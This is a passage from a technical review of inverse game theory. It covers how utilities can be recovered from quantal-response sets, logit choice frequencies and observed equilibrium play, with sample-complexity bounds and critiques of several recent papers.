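Payments give Zhang and colleagues a common unit, but the moderator cannot learn each player's scale, so we have to subtract one number per player. Their set of games also includes some with dominated actions, which Theorem 7 excludes, so we can instead start from one permitted game and vary its utilities only slightly. Neither change affects how the bound grows with n, M or ε.

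The bound is on the number of rounds, and the moderator may learn more by repeating a mechanism many times. But even if it learns all the quantal-response sets for one mechanism, it gets answers to at most m − 1 yes-or-no questions for each player and recommendation, or at most n·m·(m − 1) bits in total. This limit does not depend on the precision ε, so the query count must also grow at least as fast as log(1/ε).

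The counting argument leaves open whether the moderator could avoid the factor exp(βC). If it uses only the sets, it cannot avoid exponential growth in β. To locate the tie between *a* and *c* in the example, for instance, it has to wait for choices whose probability near that tie shrinks like exp(−β/2). It could avoid this wait by using choice frequencies. When the player hears *c* at a belief between 2/5 and 1/2, she chooses only between *b* and *c*, and the log-odds are β·(5p − 2). When she hears *a* at a belief between 1/2 and 2/3, she chooses only between *a* and *b*, and the log-odds are β·(2 − 3p). As p changes, these log-odds change at rates in the ratio 5 to 3, whatever β is. This ratio fixes the relative scale of w(*b*, *c*) and w(*a*, *b*), so the moderator could find that scale from common choices near the two visible ties without locating the hidden one.

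## Ordinary logit choice: recovery from frequencies at inverse-square cost

Under the ordinary logit rule, the moderator has to learn from how often each action occurs. The moderator can recover utilities from these frequencies in more games than from quantal-response sets, but each further decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many choices.

### From frequencies to utility differences

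When we divide one action's logit probability by another's, the common denominator cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

ln[P(*a′*)/P(*a*)] = β·[U(*a′*) − U(*a*)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of *a′* against *a*. Dividing it by β gives the difference in expected utility.

Suppose β = 1 in the three-action example, where *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4). The moderator observes the player once when the player is certain her opponent will play L, and once when she is certain he will play R.

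| Action | Frequency if she is certain of L | Frequency if she is certain of R |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 72.14% | 1.59% |
| *b* | 26.54% | 11.73% |
| *c* | 1.32% | 86.68% |

Up to rounding, the log-odds of *b* against *a* are ln(26.54/72.14) = −1 in the first column and ln(11.73/1.59) = 2 in the second, which gives the utility-difference vector w(*a*, *b*) = (−1, 2). The log-odds of *c* against *b* give w(*b*, *c*) = (−3, 2) in the same way. With exact frequencies, these two queries replace the 29 mechanisms in the binary search. In general, the moderator needs d queries per player, where d is the number of combinations of the other players' actions.

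The method also works in games that Theorem 4 excludes. In the prisoner's dilemma with C = (3, 0) and D = (5, 1), quantal-response sets show only that defecting is always better. A logit player with β = 1 defects 88 per cent of the time against a cooperator and 73 per cent of the time against a defector. The log-odds are 2 and 1, which are exactly the gains from defecting in each case. The method also works when the utility vectors lie on one line, because β is the same for every pair of actions and so the log-odds put all pairs on the same scale.

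### The rationality parameter and the unit of utility

Frequencies depend only on the product of β and the utilities. If the moderator knows β, it can find every utility difference in its proper unit, and only the added constants t remain unknown. If it does not know β, the positive factor λ is unknown too, so it can narrow the utilities only to a positive affine class.

Wu and colleagues assume that β is known from earlier experiments. They take their value of 7.6 from two of these experiments and a range of 4 to 16 from three others, the oldest from 1960. These values apply to utilities scaled from 0 to 1. The utilities in the three-action example run from 0 to 4, so 7.6 corresponds to β = 1.9 there, and the range becomes 1 to 4.

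Borrowed values of β like these cannot really supply the missing unit. The experimenters had set the payoffs and knew their range, but an observer who does not know a player's utilities does not know what range to scale to 1. If the observer assumes β = 7.6 and the right value is 16, every estimated utility difference is 2.1 times its true size. If the right value is 4, every estimate is about half its true size. The error is harmless within the game because it multiplies all the differences by the same factor, and the predicted logit frequencies are still right if the observer keeps using the same β. The error matters when the observer compares utilities with something outside the game, for instance to work out what payment would change the player's mind.

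A change in β from one query to another is more harmful. If the player is more careful when she is certain of R, with β = 2 instead of 1, the moderator would infer w(*a*, *b*) = (−1, 4) and place the tie between *a* and *b* at p = 4/5 instead of 2/3.

### Recovery from exact response probabilities

In the moderator's protocol, the player is certain of L only if she trusts her opponent to follow his recommendation, but an opponent who also chooses by the logit rule will sometimes ignore it. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by studying a leader who carries out her own commitment. They prove that when the leader has d actions and the follower has m, the leader can recover the follower's utility differences exactly from his response probabilities to d mixed strategies, as long as none of these strategies is a weighted sum of the others.

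The proof works by counting equations. Each response gives m − 1 independent log-odds, so d responses give d(m − 1) linear equations, as many as there are unknown utility differences. The number of strategies does not depend on how many actions the follower has.

Any d independent strategies will do if the probabilities are exact, but with estimated probabilities the choice matters. Suppose the leader in the three-action example plays L with probability 0.6 and then with probability 0.4. With β = 1, the log-odds of *b* against *a* are 0.2 and 0.8, and solving the two equations gives

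- against L: 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1
- against R: 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2

If each log-odds is wrong by 0.01, the results can be wrong by 0.05. Pure strategies do not magnify errors in this way, so Wu and colleagues build their method, PURE, on the leader's d pure strategies alone. They also avoid mixed strategies because followers may misjudge the probabilities, and because a platform or policymaker may not be free to keep changing its prices or rules.

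In the earlier example from Wu and colleagues, the follower earns 0.9 from one action and 1 from the other. A rational follower would never take the 0.9 action, but the leader might still care about it because of her own utilities, which are listed first below.

| | Follower's action 1 | Follower's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's action 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader's action 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

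Against a best responder, the leader should take action 2 and earn 1.1. But a logit follower with β = 7.6 takes his action 1 about 32 per cent of the time, so she loses 30.8 on average with her action 2 and earns 32.5 with her action 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that she give action 1 some probability. But the follower's probabilities here do not depend on what she does, so she should always play action 1 unless β is above about 69. She could learn this from how often he takes his action 1, without calculating any utilities. In larger games, she needs the utilities to predict his response to commitments she has not tried.

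Wu and colleagues also show how accurate the estimates have to be if the leader wants to use them against a best responder. For each follower action, find the commitment that makes it the best one by the widest margin. The smallest of these margins is the inducibility gap, σ. In the three-action example the margins are 1 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 2 for *c*, so σ is 0.5, or 0.125 once we scale the utilities to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the errors in the estimated table add up to at most e, and the gap calculated from that table is more than 5e. The leader can then come within

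6e/(σ − 2e)

of her best possible result, on a scale where her own utilities also run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.125 and e = 0.001, she loses at most 0.049. She achieves this by moving her commitment slightly towards one that favours the response she wants, so that small errors cannot change it. The guarantee does not cover games with dominated actions such as the one in the table, where σ is negative.

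### The cost of seeing one choice at a time

An observer normally sees single actions and has to estimate the probabilities from them. For this case, Wu and colleagues give a sample count of order

d·log(d·m/δ) / (ρ·β²·ε²),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure, ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action in response to the strategies tried, and ε is the average error in the recovered utilities. They measure this error after choosing the best added constant for each of the leader's actions, because no choice can reveal those constants.

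Estimating a probability of at least ρ to within a proportional error of η takes about 1/(ρ·η²) observed choices, times a logarithmic factor so that all the estimates are accurate at once. When η is small, this error shifts the logarithm of the probability by about η, and so the utility by about η/β. Setting η = β·ε and repeating the estimation for each of the d strategies gives the formula.

A larger β makes the log-odds respond more strongly to utility, but it also makes inferior actions rarer and their frequencies harder to estimate. Suppose a player has two actions, one of which is better by 1, and an observer knows β. To estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.01, the observer needs about 1/(P·(1 − P)·β²·0.01²) choices, where P is the probability that the player chooses the better action.

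| β | How often she takes the better action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 4,010,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 51,000 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2,200,000 |

The number of choices needed is lowest when β times the difference is about 2.4. The paper's subtitle calls bounded rationality a "blessing", but the table supports this only for moderate noise.

Wu and colleagues write that 1/ρ grows in proportion to the number of follower actions for typical values of β. This treats β as a constant, but 1/ρ can grow exponentially with β. If a follower with β = 7.6 has nine actions worth 1 and one worth 0, it chooses the worst action about once in 18,000 choices. Learning the utilities of a highly rational follower therefore takes many observations under the ordinary logit rule, as it does under the improvement-only rule.

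### Tests on simulated followers

Wu and colleagues tested PURE on randomly generated games because they needed to know the true utilities and could not access the existing human-subject data, which are proprietary. In the standard setting, both players had ten actions and β was 8. Each follower utility was a weighted average of a random number and a bonus for matching the leader's action, with weight 0.2 on the bonus. They averaged the results over five games and used up to ten million choices.

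The estimates improved steadily for every β from 0.5 to 16, though low β slowed learning and high β made the early estimates erratic. Raising the weight on the bonus also slowed learning, because the follower then concentrated on one action. In games with 20 actions on each side, the number of linearly independent rows in the follower's utility table made little difference.

With the number of choices fixed at ten million, the error grew almost in proportion to the number of leader actions. This is faster than the theorem implies, although Wu and colleagues describe it as exactly what the theorem predicts. Apart from the logarithm, the number of choices is proportional to d/ε², so the error should grow with the square root of d. Doubling the number of leader actions should therefore raise the error by about 40 per cent. The experiments support the method but do not confirm this part of the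 theory.

PURE did much better than learning from randomly chosen mixed strategies. With a million choices in total, Wu and colleagues compared PURE's ten pure strategies with sets of between a hundred and a million random ones. They attributed the difference to poorer estimates of the response to each random strategy. The magnification of errors probably contributed too, because a random mixture of ten actions gives each action a probability of about 10 per cent on average, which makes the random strategies similar to one another. For the two largest sets, they also had to replace the exact solver with gradient descent, which gave much worse results, so the gap in those comparisons is partly due to the solver.

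In a security game with ten targets, the estimates also converged significantly faster when the method used the game's structure. A reward and a cost for each target determine all the attacker's utilities, which leaves 20 numbers to learn instead of 100.

Pure strategies work badly when the follower is highly rational. In the three-action example with β = 4, a player who is certain of L takes *c* about once in nine million choices. If her belief in L is only 0.6, she takes it about once in 80. A variant called PURE-Exp makes this kind of adjustment whenever the responses to a strategy concentrate on one action, replacing that strategy with an equal mixture of the original pure strategy and a random one. This improved the estimates for more rational followers, although they still got worse as β rose further.

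Every experiment that Wu and colleagues describe uses followers who obey the logit rule exactly, with a β that the leader knows. Their suggestion in the abstract that the method is robust "beyond the strict quantal response model" therefore remains a conjecture.

### Why no method avoids the inverse square

Wu and colleagues call their sample count tight, but their lower bound is on the number of choices needed to estimate response probabilities to a given proportional accuracy. Another method might conceivably learn utilities without estimating those probabilities so accurately. A more general argument shows that no method can succeed with a logarithmic number of samples.

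The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation provides, on average, for the true distribution P against an alternative Q. It is the average of ln[P(*a*)/Q(*a*)] when the actions come from P.

Suppose that the entries of two utility tables differ by at most ε. At any belief, the expected utility of each action *a* then differs by some amount h(*a*) between −ε and ε. Under the logit rule,

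Q(*a*) = P(*a*)·exp(β·h(*a*))/Z, where Z = Σ P(*a*)·exp(β·h(*a*)),

and the divergence is

ln Z − β·Σ P(*a*)·h(*a*).

For small x, exp(x) is about 1 + x + x²/2. The terms proportional to ε cancel, leaving about half the variance of β·h. By Hoeffding's lemma, the divergence is at most (β·ε)²/2 at every belief, so the moderator cannot exceed this bound by choosing better mechanisms.

Nor does it help to choose each mechanism in the light of earlier responses. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, use a lemma according to which the divergences of successive experiments add up even when each experiment depends on the results so far. After T choices, the total is therefore at most T·(β·ε)²/2. To tell two tables apart with a 1 per cent chance of error either way, the moderator needs a total divergence of at least 4.5, which means

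T ≥ 9/(β·ε)².

Now suppose one table's utility against L is higher by a small ε for *b* and lower by ε for *a*. The difference between *a* and *b* then changes by 2ε, so a moderator who could estimate that difference with an error below ε could tell the tables apart. With β = 1, an error below 0.01 takes at least 90,000 choices, and an error below 0.001 takes at least nine million. These figures apply even if the moderator knows β, which can only make the task easier.

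Even the best queries therefore improve only the constant factor in the error. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has the leader always pick the action with the greatest Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the response probabilities depend on the unknown parameters. She knows β and the form of the follower's cost function, and updates her estimates after each response. The paper proves that, under regularity conditions, her error after T responses shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many responses. For a player with two actions, each choice carries Fisher information β²·P·(1 − P) about the utility difference, which is at most β²/4. This maximum is reached at a belief that makes both actions equally likely, and even there 10,000 choices with β = 1 leave a standard error of 0.02.

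### Searching for a gradual change or a jump

Under the ordinary logit rule, the moderator could also look for ties by binary search, checking which of two actions the player takes more often. Karp and Kleinberg studied this kind of search with a row of n biased coins. The probability of heads rises along the row, but the searcher does not know the probabilities and has to find where they pass a target such as 1/2. One application is placing a new tennis player on a ranked ladder, where each coin flip is a match against an established player.

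The search takes on the order of log(n)/ε² tosses, where ε is the allowed error in the probability of heads, and Karp and Kleinberg prove that no method does better by more than a constant factor. One of their algorithms avoids the extra repetitions of an ordinary binary search by continuing to toss the coins at both ends of the current interval and returning to the previous, wider one if the results suggest that the target lies outside the current interval.

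At a given belief p, the player's choices between *b* and *c* are like tosses of a biased coin. With β = 1, the log-odds of *c* against *b* are 2 − 5p, so the probability of *c* rather than *b* passes gradually through 1/2 at the tie, p = 2/5. At a distance of 0.01 from the tie, this probability differs from 1/2 by only 0.0125, and the moderator needs about 8,700 choices between *b* and *c* to tell which side of the tie the belief is on with a 1 per cent chance of error. At a distance of 0.001, the moderator needs about 870,000. Under the improvement-only rule, the seven choices calculated in the last section are enough at either distance.

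*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* draws a similar distinction between a 1974 model, in which every coin is biased by the same amount, and a more general one, in which coins near the target may be indistinguishable from it. Because the bias is fixed in the 1974 model, the number of observations grows only logarithmically as the search gets finer. Under the logit rule, the bias shrinks as the search approaches the target, and each halving of the distance quadruples the number of observations needed for a comparison.

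Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, show how the speed of learning a threshold depends on how the answer probabilities change near it. Their learner chooses points on a line, receives a noisy yes or no at each, and estimates the threshold where yes becomes the likelier answer. Near the threshold, the probability of yes differs from 1/2 by an amount proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1. If κ = 1, the probability jumps at the threshold, and the number of answers needed grows only logarithmically with the precision, about as it would without noise. If κ = 2, the probability changes roughly linearly, as it does under the logit rule. Castro and Nowak prove that the excess classification error then cannot shrink faster than 1/T after T answers. This error grows with the square of the distance between the estimated and true thresholds,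 so that distance cannot shrink faster than 1/√T.

The lower bound does not apply to the improvement-only rule because that rule's choice probabilities jump at a tie. If two utility tables place a tie at slightly different beliefs and the moderator tests a belief between them, one table gives the tested action a substantial probability and the other gives it zero. A single occurrence of the action then rules out the second table. The divergence from the first table to the second is therefore infinite, however close the two ties are.

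However, Castro and Nowak regard κ = 2 as the most likely case in practice, because small random errors in the learner's query points turn a jump into a slope. In the moderator's problem, small errors in the player's belief would do the same. Once the search narrowed to the size of those errors, the number of observations needed would again grow as the inverse square of the target error.

### A player with β = 0

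The two rules differ most when β is zero. The moderator then learns nothing about an ordinary logit player's utilities, no matter how many choices she makes. An improvement-only player is equally likely to choose any of the actions that are at least as good as the advice, so the moderator can still learn her utilities from her quantal-response sets. Alanqary and colleagues note that each test then takes only about m·ln(1/δ) choices, which is 14 for three actions and δ = 0.01.

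Even at β = 0, which Alanqary and colleagues describe as maximally noisy behaviour, an improvement-only player never takes an action that is worse than the advice. Under the ordinary logit rule, β determines how well a player tells good actions from bad. An improvement-only player makes that distinction perfectly at every β, and β affects only how strongly she favours large improvements over small ones. An estimate of β from experiments on ordinary logit choice is therefore of little use for predicting how she would behave.

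The table compares what an observer can learn from each kind of feedback and how many observations that takes. In the logit rows, the counts are for learning about one player.

| Feedback | What it identifies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses | Proportions of the utility differences between actions that tie for best, not always on a common scale | Order log(1/ε) queries per tie, plus a search for the best-response regions that can take exponentially many |
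| Quantal-response sets, improvement-only rule | Utilities up to positive affine equivalence, in generic games without weakly dominated actions | Order n·m·M·log(1/ε) mechanisms; the sample count is nearly logarithmic in 1/ε but can grow exponentially with β |
| Exact logit probabilities, β known | All utility differences, in any game | d queries |
| Exact logit probabilities, β positive but unknown | Utilities up to positive affine equivalence, in any game | d queries |
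| Single logit choices, β known and positive | All utility differences, with average error ε | d queries and order d·log(d·m/δ)/(ρ·β²·ε²) choices |
| Single logit choices, β = 0 | Nothing | No number of choices is enough |

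## Learning from equilibrium play without choosing the queries

The moderator can show a player different beliefs and compare her responses, but many observers can only watch. For example, when firms set prices or drivers pick roads, play settles down and the observer sees the same equilibrium repeatedly. If that equilibrium is a QRE, each player responds to only one belief, the actual mixture the others play.

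Suppose the player in the three-action example, with *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4), follows the ordinary logit rule with β = 1, and her opponent settles on L half the time. She then plays *b* 45 per cent of the time and *a* and *c* 27 per cent each. If w(*a*, *b*) = (x₁, x₂) and w(*a*, *c*) = (y₁, y₂), her log-odds give the observer two equations:

- (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 0.5
- (y₁ + y₂)/2 = 0

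The true values, (−1, 2) and (−4, 4), satisfy both equations. So do (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), which describe a player who likes *b* slightly better and does not care what her opponent does. More observations make the right-hand sides more accurate but add no equations. The two sets of values predict the same play until the opponent changes how often he plays L. If he starts playing it 90 per cent of the time, a player with the true values raises her use of *a* from 27 to 65 per cent, while a player with the other values does not change her play.

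In general, a player with m actions gives m − 1 equations for d(m − 1) unknown utility differences, where d is the number of combinations of the others' actions. With ten drivers and three roads, each driver gives two equations for 39,366 unknowns.

### When the players make no mistakes

We can infer even less about utilities from observed Nash play. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines an inverse Nash equilibrium as a set of payoff functions for which the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Such a set always exists, because nobody can gain by deviating if every utility is zero. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) treat this as the basic difficulty of the subject. A QRE with a known positive β at least rules out the zero game, unless all players choose uniformly at random.

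One response is to estimate every payoff table that fits and choose among them later. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how many observations this takes when two players, each with n actions, play a fixed equilibrium. Its procedure counts how often each action occurs and returns all the payoff tables for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

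With exact Nash play, this can fail however long the observer watches. Suppose a player has two actions, Top and Bottom, and her opponent always does the same thing. If she always plays Bottom, it must be at least as good as Top. If she plays Top once in a million rounds, the two must be exactly equally good. These are very different sets of utilities, but an observer would probably need about a million rounds to tell the two players apart. Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. The number of observations is then of order

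(n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

plus the time it takes to see every action that the players use. Here δ is the allowed chance of failure and ε is the largest distance between the estimated set and the true one.

The minimum probability is unnecessary if the players may fall short of a best response by some α > 0, but the main term is then divided by α, so a smaller tolerance requires more observations. Barbara and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both cases (for small ε when α is positive). The observer can therefore estimate the set accurately, but the set still contains the zero game.

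### What can fill the gap

To narrow the set, the observer has to know something about the game beforehand. For example, the observer may know that the game is zero-sum, so that one table describes both players. This also exposes most of the constants that are normally hidden. If we add 1 to the player's utilities against L, we subtract 1 from her opponent's utility from playing L, and he plays it less often. The observer can therefore learn from his choices how much his actions help or hurt her, which her own choices cannot reveal. Only a single constant added to the whole table stays hidden.

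Assuming the game is zero-sum is still not enough to identify the payoffs from equilibrium play. A table with m rows and n columns has mn − 1 unknowns, and the two players' log-odds give m + n − 2 equations. This leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) more unknowns than equations, which is at least one when each player has at least two actions.

The observer can also assume that utilities are linear in known features, which leaves a few weights to learn instead of a whole table of utilities. Waugh and colleagues give the example of drivers whose travel times, distances and numbers of intersections are easy to measure, although nobody knows how much the drivers care about each.

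The counts for the three-action example, with β known, are as follows.

| What the observer assumes | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either player's utilities | 7 | 3 |
| The game is zero-sum | 5 | 3 |
| Zero-sum, with three known features | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing, but sees her at two different beliefs | 4 (hers only) | 4 |

To see the third row at work, suppose the example is zero-sum and β = 1. In the QRE she plays *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.241, 0.441 and 0.317, and he plays L with probability 0.466. The observer knows that a wrong bet pays nothing and that both correct bets pay the same amount, x. The hedge pays y against L and z against R. Comparing *c* with *a* gives

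(1 − 2 × 0.4658)·x = ln(0.3174/0.2415), or 0.0684·x = 0.2736,

so x is 4. The other two log-odds then give y = 3 and z = 2.

There are enough equations to solve for the unknowns, but the first gives an imprecise estimate of x because the equilibrium is close to p = 1/2, where the two bets are worth the same whatever x is. If the observer estimated p as 0.476 instead of 0.466, the estimate of x would be 5.7. After 10,000 rounds, the standard error of x is about 0.7. An observer who could make the player certain of L would reduce it to about 0.09 with the same number of choices.

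### Variables that move one player

The last row of the table requires a second belief, which sometimes arises without the observer choosing it. Suppose a subsidy makes L more attractive to the opponent but leaves the player's utilities unchanged. The opponent goes from playing L 40 per cent of the time to 60 per cent, and the player's log-odds of *b* against *a* fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Wu and colleagues' leader could have produced the same two data points by committing to two mixed strategies, and the observer can solve for w(*a*, *b*) = (−1, 2) in the same way.

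Economists call the assumption behind this an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the subsidy from the player's own utility function. In *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction*, Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2006) developed a method for games in which each player has private information about her own payoffs. With logit errors, the choice probabilities have the same form as in a QRE. In methods of this kind, the analyst first estimates how the players' choice probabilities vary with the observed circumstances, then treats those probabilities as beliefs and fits each player's utilities as in an ordinary choice model. Bajari and colleagues report that standard statistical packages can usually do the estimation. They applied the method to recommendations of high-technology stocks between 1998 and 2003, and found that strategic motives appeared to matter to the stock analysts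 who made them.

*Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) also uses exclusion restrictions, in games where players know one another's payoffs. It combines these restrictions with "identification at infinity", which relies on circumstances so extreme that some players' actions are practically certain. These cases resemble the moderator's simplest query, in which the player knows exactly what the others will do.

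An exclusion restriction is an assumption about motives, and the observer may not be able to tell from the choices that it is wrong. Suppose the subsidy also makes *b* more attractive to the player by 0.3. Her log-odds then fall only to 0.5, and the observer infers w(*a*, *b*) = (−0.1, 1.4). The error of 0.3 in one observation produces errors of 0.9 and 0.6 in the two entries of w(*a*, *b*), because the observer must extrapolate from beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 to beliefs of 0 and 1.

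Two-step methods usually also assume that all the data come from the same equilibrium. If the opponent wants to match the player's bets, he can play L 90 per cent of the time in one equilibrium and 10 per cent in another. If an observer pools equal numbers of observations from both, the opponent will seem to play L half the time, while the player chooses *a*, *b* and *c* 34, 25 and 41 per cent of the time. The observer would conclude that the hedge is the player's worst action at p = 1/2, when it is her best.

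### From predicting play to fitting payoffs

Waugh and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, aimed instead to predict behaviour, and they did so without choosing a single utility function. Their article extends work they published in 2011. They assume that utilities are linear in known features, with the same unknown weights for every player, and they allow correlated play, as when a traffic light coordinates drivers. They measure how far the observed play is from equilibrium by its regret, the most that any player could gain by a systematic change of action. The predicted play must have no more regret than the observed play under every possible set of weights, so it is at least as rational as the observed play whatever the true weights are.

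These requirements define a convex set of possible predictions, which Waugh and colleagues call the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. They pick the distribution in this set with the greatest entropy, to assume as little as possible beyond the requirements. They show that a small number of observations is enough for accurate prediction. Their tests include a synthetic routing game and data on hotel chains entering markets in Texas.

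Kuleshov and Schrijvers studied in 2015 how hard it is to compute utilities that explain an observed equilibrium in games with descriptions more compact than a full payoff table. Barbara and colleagues describe the pair's methods as mainly looking for a feasible point of a linear or convex program, under restrictions on the game's structure. Once the strategies are known, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the utilities, so computing utilities from an equilibrium is easier in this respect than the reverse. But the program returns only one of many possible explanations, and it needs further restrictions to exclude useless ones, such as the game in which every payoff is zero.

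In *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019) describe a method they had introduced the year before. It starts from a guess at the payoffs, computes the QRE, and scores the guess by the probability the QRE gives to the actions the players took. It then calculates how a small change in each payoff would move the equilibrium, and adjusts the payoffs to improve the score. The payoffs can depend on observed features through a neural network. If several sets of payoffs explain the play equally well, the one the method finds can depend on the starting guess.

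The 2018 version fixed the rationality parameter at 1 for every player. In the 2019 paper, Ling and colleagues learn it from the data and let it differ between players and between stages of a game. They also replace the logit rule with a nested version that groups similar options, which deals with problems such as the two bicycles and the pony.

In a zero-sum game, changing one player's β is not equivalent to rescaling the payoffs. Ling and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. If one player has a higher β than the other, they play different mixed strategies at equilibrium. No symmetric payoff table can reproduce this with equal values of β, because the equilibrium would also be symmetric. In a general game, each player's β can be absorbed into the scale of her own utilities, but in a zero-sum game both players share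 one payoff table with a single scale.

Most of the speed tests in the 2019 paper use randomly generated games, where the new solver was orders of magnitude faster than the old one. Ling and colleagues also fitted real data, but the data came from an information-gathering game with only one player.

### Zero-sum games with known features

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study when a zero-sum QRE determines the payoffs uniquely and how fast an observer can learn them. Each player maximises expected payoff plus 1/β times the entropy of their own mixed strategy. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the second term rewards randomness. The strategy that maximises the sum is exactly the logit rule. A zero-sum game has only one such equilibrium, so the observer does not risk mixing data from several.

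The payoffs are a weighted sum of k known features, and β is known. Each player's log-odds against a reference action are linear in the weights, which gives m + n − 2 equations in total. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank k. This requires k to be at most m + n − 2, but that bound is not sufficient. For instance, a feature with the same value in every action profile drops out of all the equations.

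The coefficients depend on the equilibrium the players reach, so that equilibrium partly determines whether the observer can learn the payoffs. In the zero-sum example above, the rank would fall from 3 to 2 if the opponent played L exactly half the time, because the equation for x would become 0 = 0.

The estimator replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies and solves the equations by least squares. After N rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the squared errors in the payoff table is of order

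(m² + n² + (m + n)·log(1/δ))/N.

The error itself therefore shrinks like 1/√N. If the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues keep all the weights that nearly satisfy the estimated equations and are not too large. This set approaches the true set of feasible weights at the same rate but does not shrink to a point.

They tested both cases on simulated players with β = 0.5, using between a thousand and a million rounds and repeating each experiment 100 times. In the first case, one player had four actions and the other had six, and there were two features. The errors in the weights and payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate. In the second, both players had six actions and there were six features, and the weights were not unique. There were ten equations for the six weights, so some of the equations must have been redundant. The estimated payoffs did not approach the true ones, but the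 QRE computed from them approached the true QRE.

Liao and colleagues see this as a sign that the estimate remains a valid explanation of the players' behaviour. It is valid for that game, but it may not predict behaviour in others. At p = 1/2, the assumption that the player did not care about her opponent also explained her behaviour, but it gave badly wrong predictions once he changed.

### Games that unfold over time

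The same paper extends the method to Markov games, in which the players' actions earn a reward and also affect which state comes next. One example is a road network whose congestion changes each hour. At each state the players in effect play a matrix game whose payoffs combine the current reward with the expected value of everything that follows.

The observer first recovers these combined payoffs. Liao and colleagues assume that the same weights apply in every state at a given time step, so S states give S(m + n − 2) equations for k weights, which can be enough even when a single game gives too few. To isolate the reward, the observer then has to estimate the transition probabilities between states and subtract the expected future value. That value depends on later payoffs, so the rank condition has to hold at the current step and every later one to guarantee a unique reward.

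The error after T sequences of play again shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, provided every state occurs often enough. A second version of the algorithm shares information between states by fitting a parametric model of the players' strategies. This lets it handle rare states, but its guarantee covers only the average error over the states that the players visit.

The simulated Markov game had four states, six time steps, five actions per player and two features.

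| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, errors that shrink like 1/√T should fall by a factor of about 3.2. The error in the QRE falls by a factor of 2.9, but the error in the rewards falls by a factor of only 1.7 and seems to be levelling off. Liao and colleagues write that the results confirm that their reward estimates are consistent and efficient. The results support this much less for the rewards themselves than for predictions of play in the same game.

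### When the rationality parameter is unknown

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) starts from an earlier conference version of this work and drops the assumption that β is known. It writes the model in terms of the temperature τ = 1/β. Choices alone cannot separate τ from the scale of the utilities, so the equilibrium reveals only the weights divided by τ.

They remove this ambiguity by assuming that the weight vector has a known length, normally 1. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.) They prove that the weights and τ are then unique if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

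The estimator needs one more step than before. Suppose least squares gives (1.5, 2) for the weights divided by τ. This vector has length 2.5. If the true weights have length 1, τ must be 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in both the weights and τ are at most of order

√((m + n)·log(1/δ)/N),

with constants that depend on the rarest action's probability and on how close the equations are to being dependent.

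The normalisation makes it possible to estimate τ, but the choices contain no information about the length of the weight vector. If the true length is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the estimates of τ and all the weights are a fifth of their true values. The weights' proportions are still right, as Virk and colleagues confirm in a simulation where the assumed length ranges from a tenth of the true one to ten times as much. The length also depends on the units of the features, since measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres divides its weight by a thousand. Unless the observer knows the scale from another source, the method recovers utilities only up to a positive factor and expresses τ in the unit set by the normalisation.

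This also explains the comparison with the method that takes τ as given. In that comparison, each player had ten actions, there were five features, the true τ was 2, and the observer saw 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Assumed τ | Error in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length known, τ estimated | none | 0.124 |
| τ known | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| τ known | 1 | 0.503 |
| τ known | 4 | 1.045 |

Assuming τ = 1 halves all the weights, which alone causes an error of 0.5 because the true vector has length 1. Assuming τ = 4 doubles them and causes an error of 1. Scale therefore explains almost all of the difference in error. All four estimates come from the same least-squares solution, so they would be identical if we rescaled them to length 1. The new method is slightly more accurate than the one with the correct τ because its estimate has the correct length.

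The simulated errors shrank about as fast as the theorem predicts. Virk and colleagues plotted the errors against N on logarithmic scales and found slopes of −0.49 for the weights and −0.48 for τ. A slope of −0.5 would match 1/√N exactly. In a Markov game with eight states, the slope for the rewards was −0.52. Their theorem for Markov games assumes that the observer knows how states follow one another, but estimating these transitions from the same data made little difference in a further simulation.

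Both papers give the two players the same β. If the players had different values of β, an observer who knew the features of a zero-sum game could in principle also estimate the ratio between them, but this would require one more independent equation. The common scale would still have to come from a source other than the observed play.

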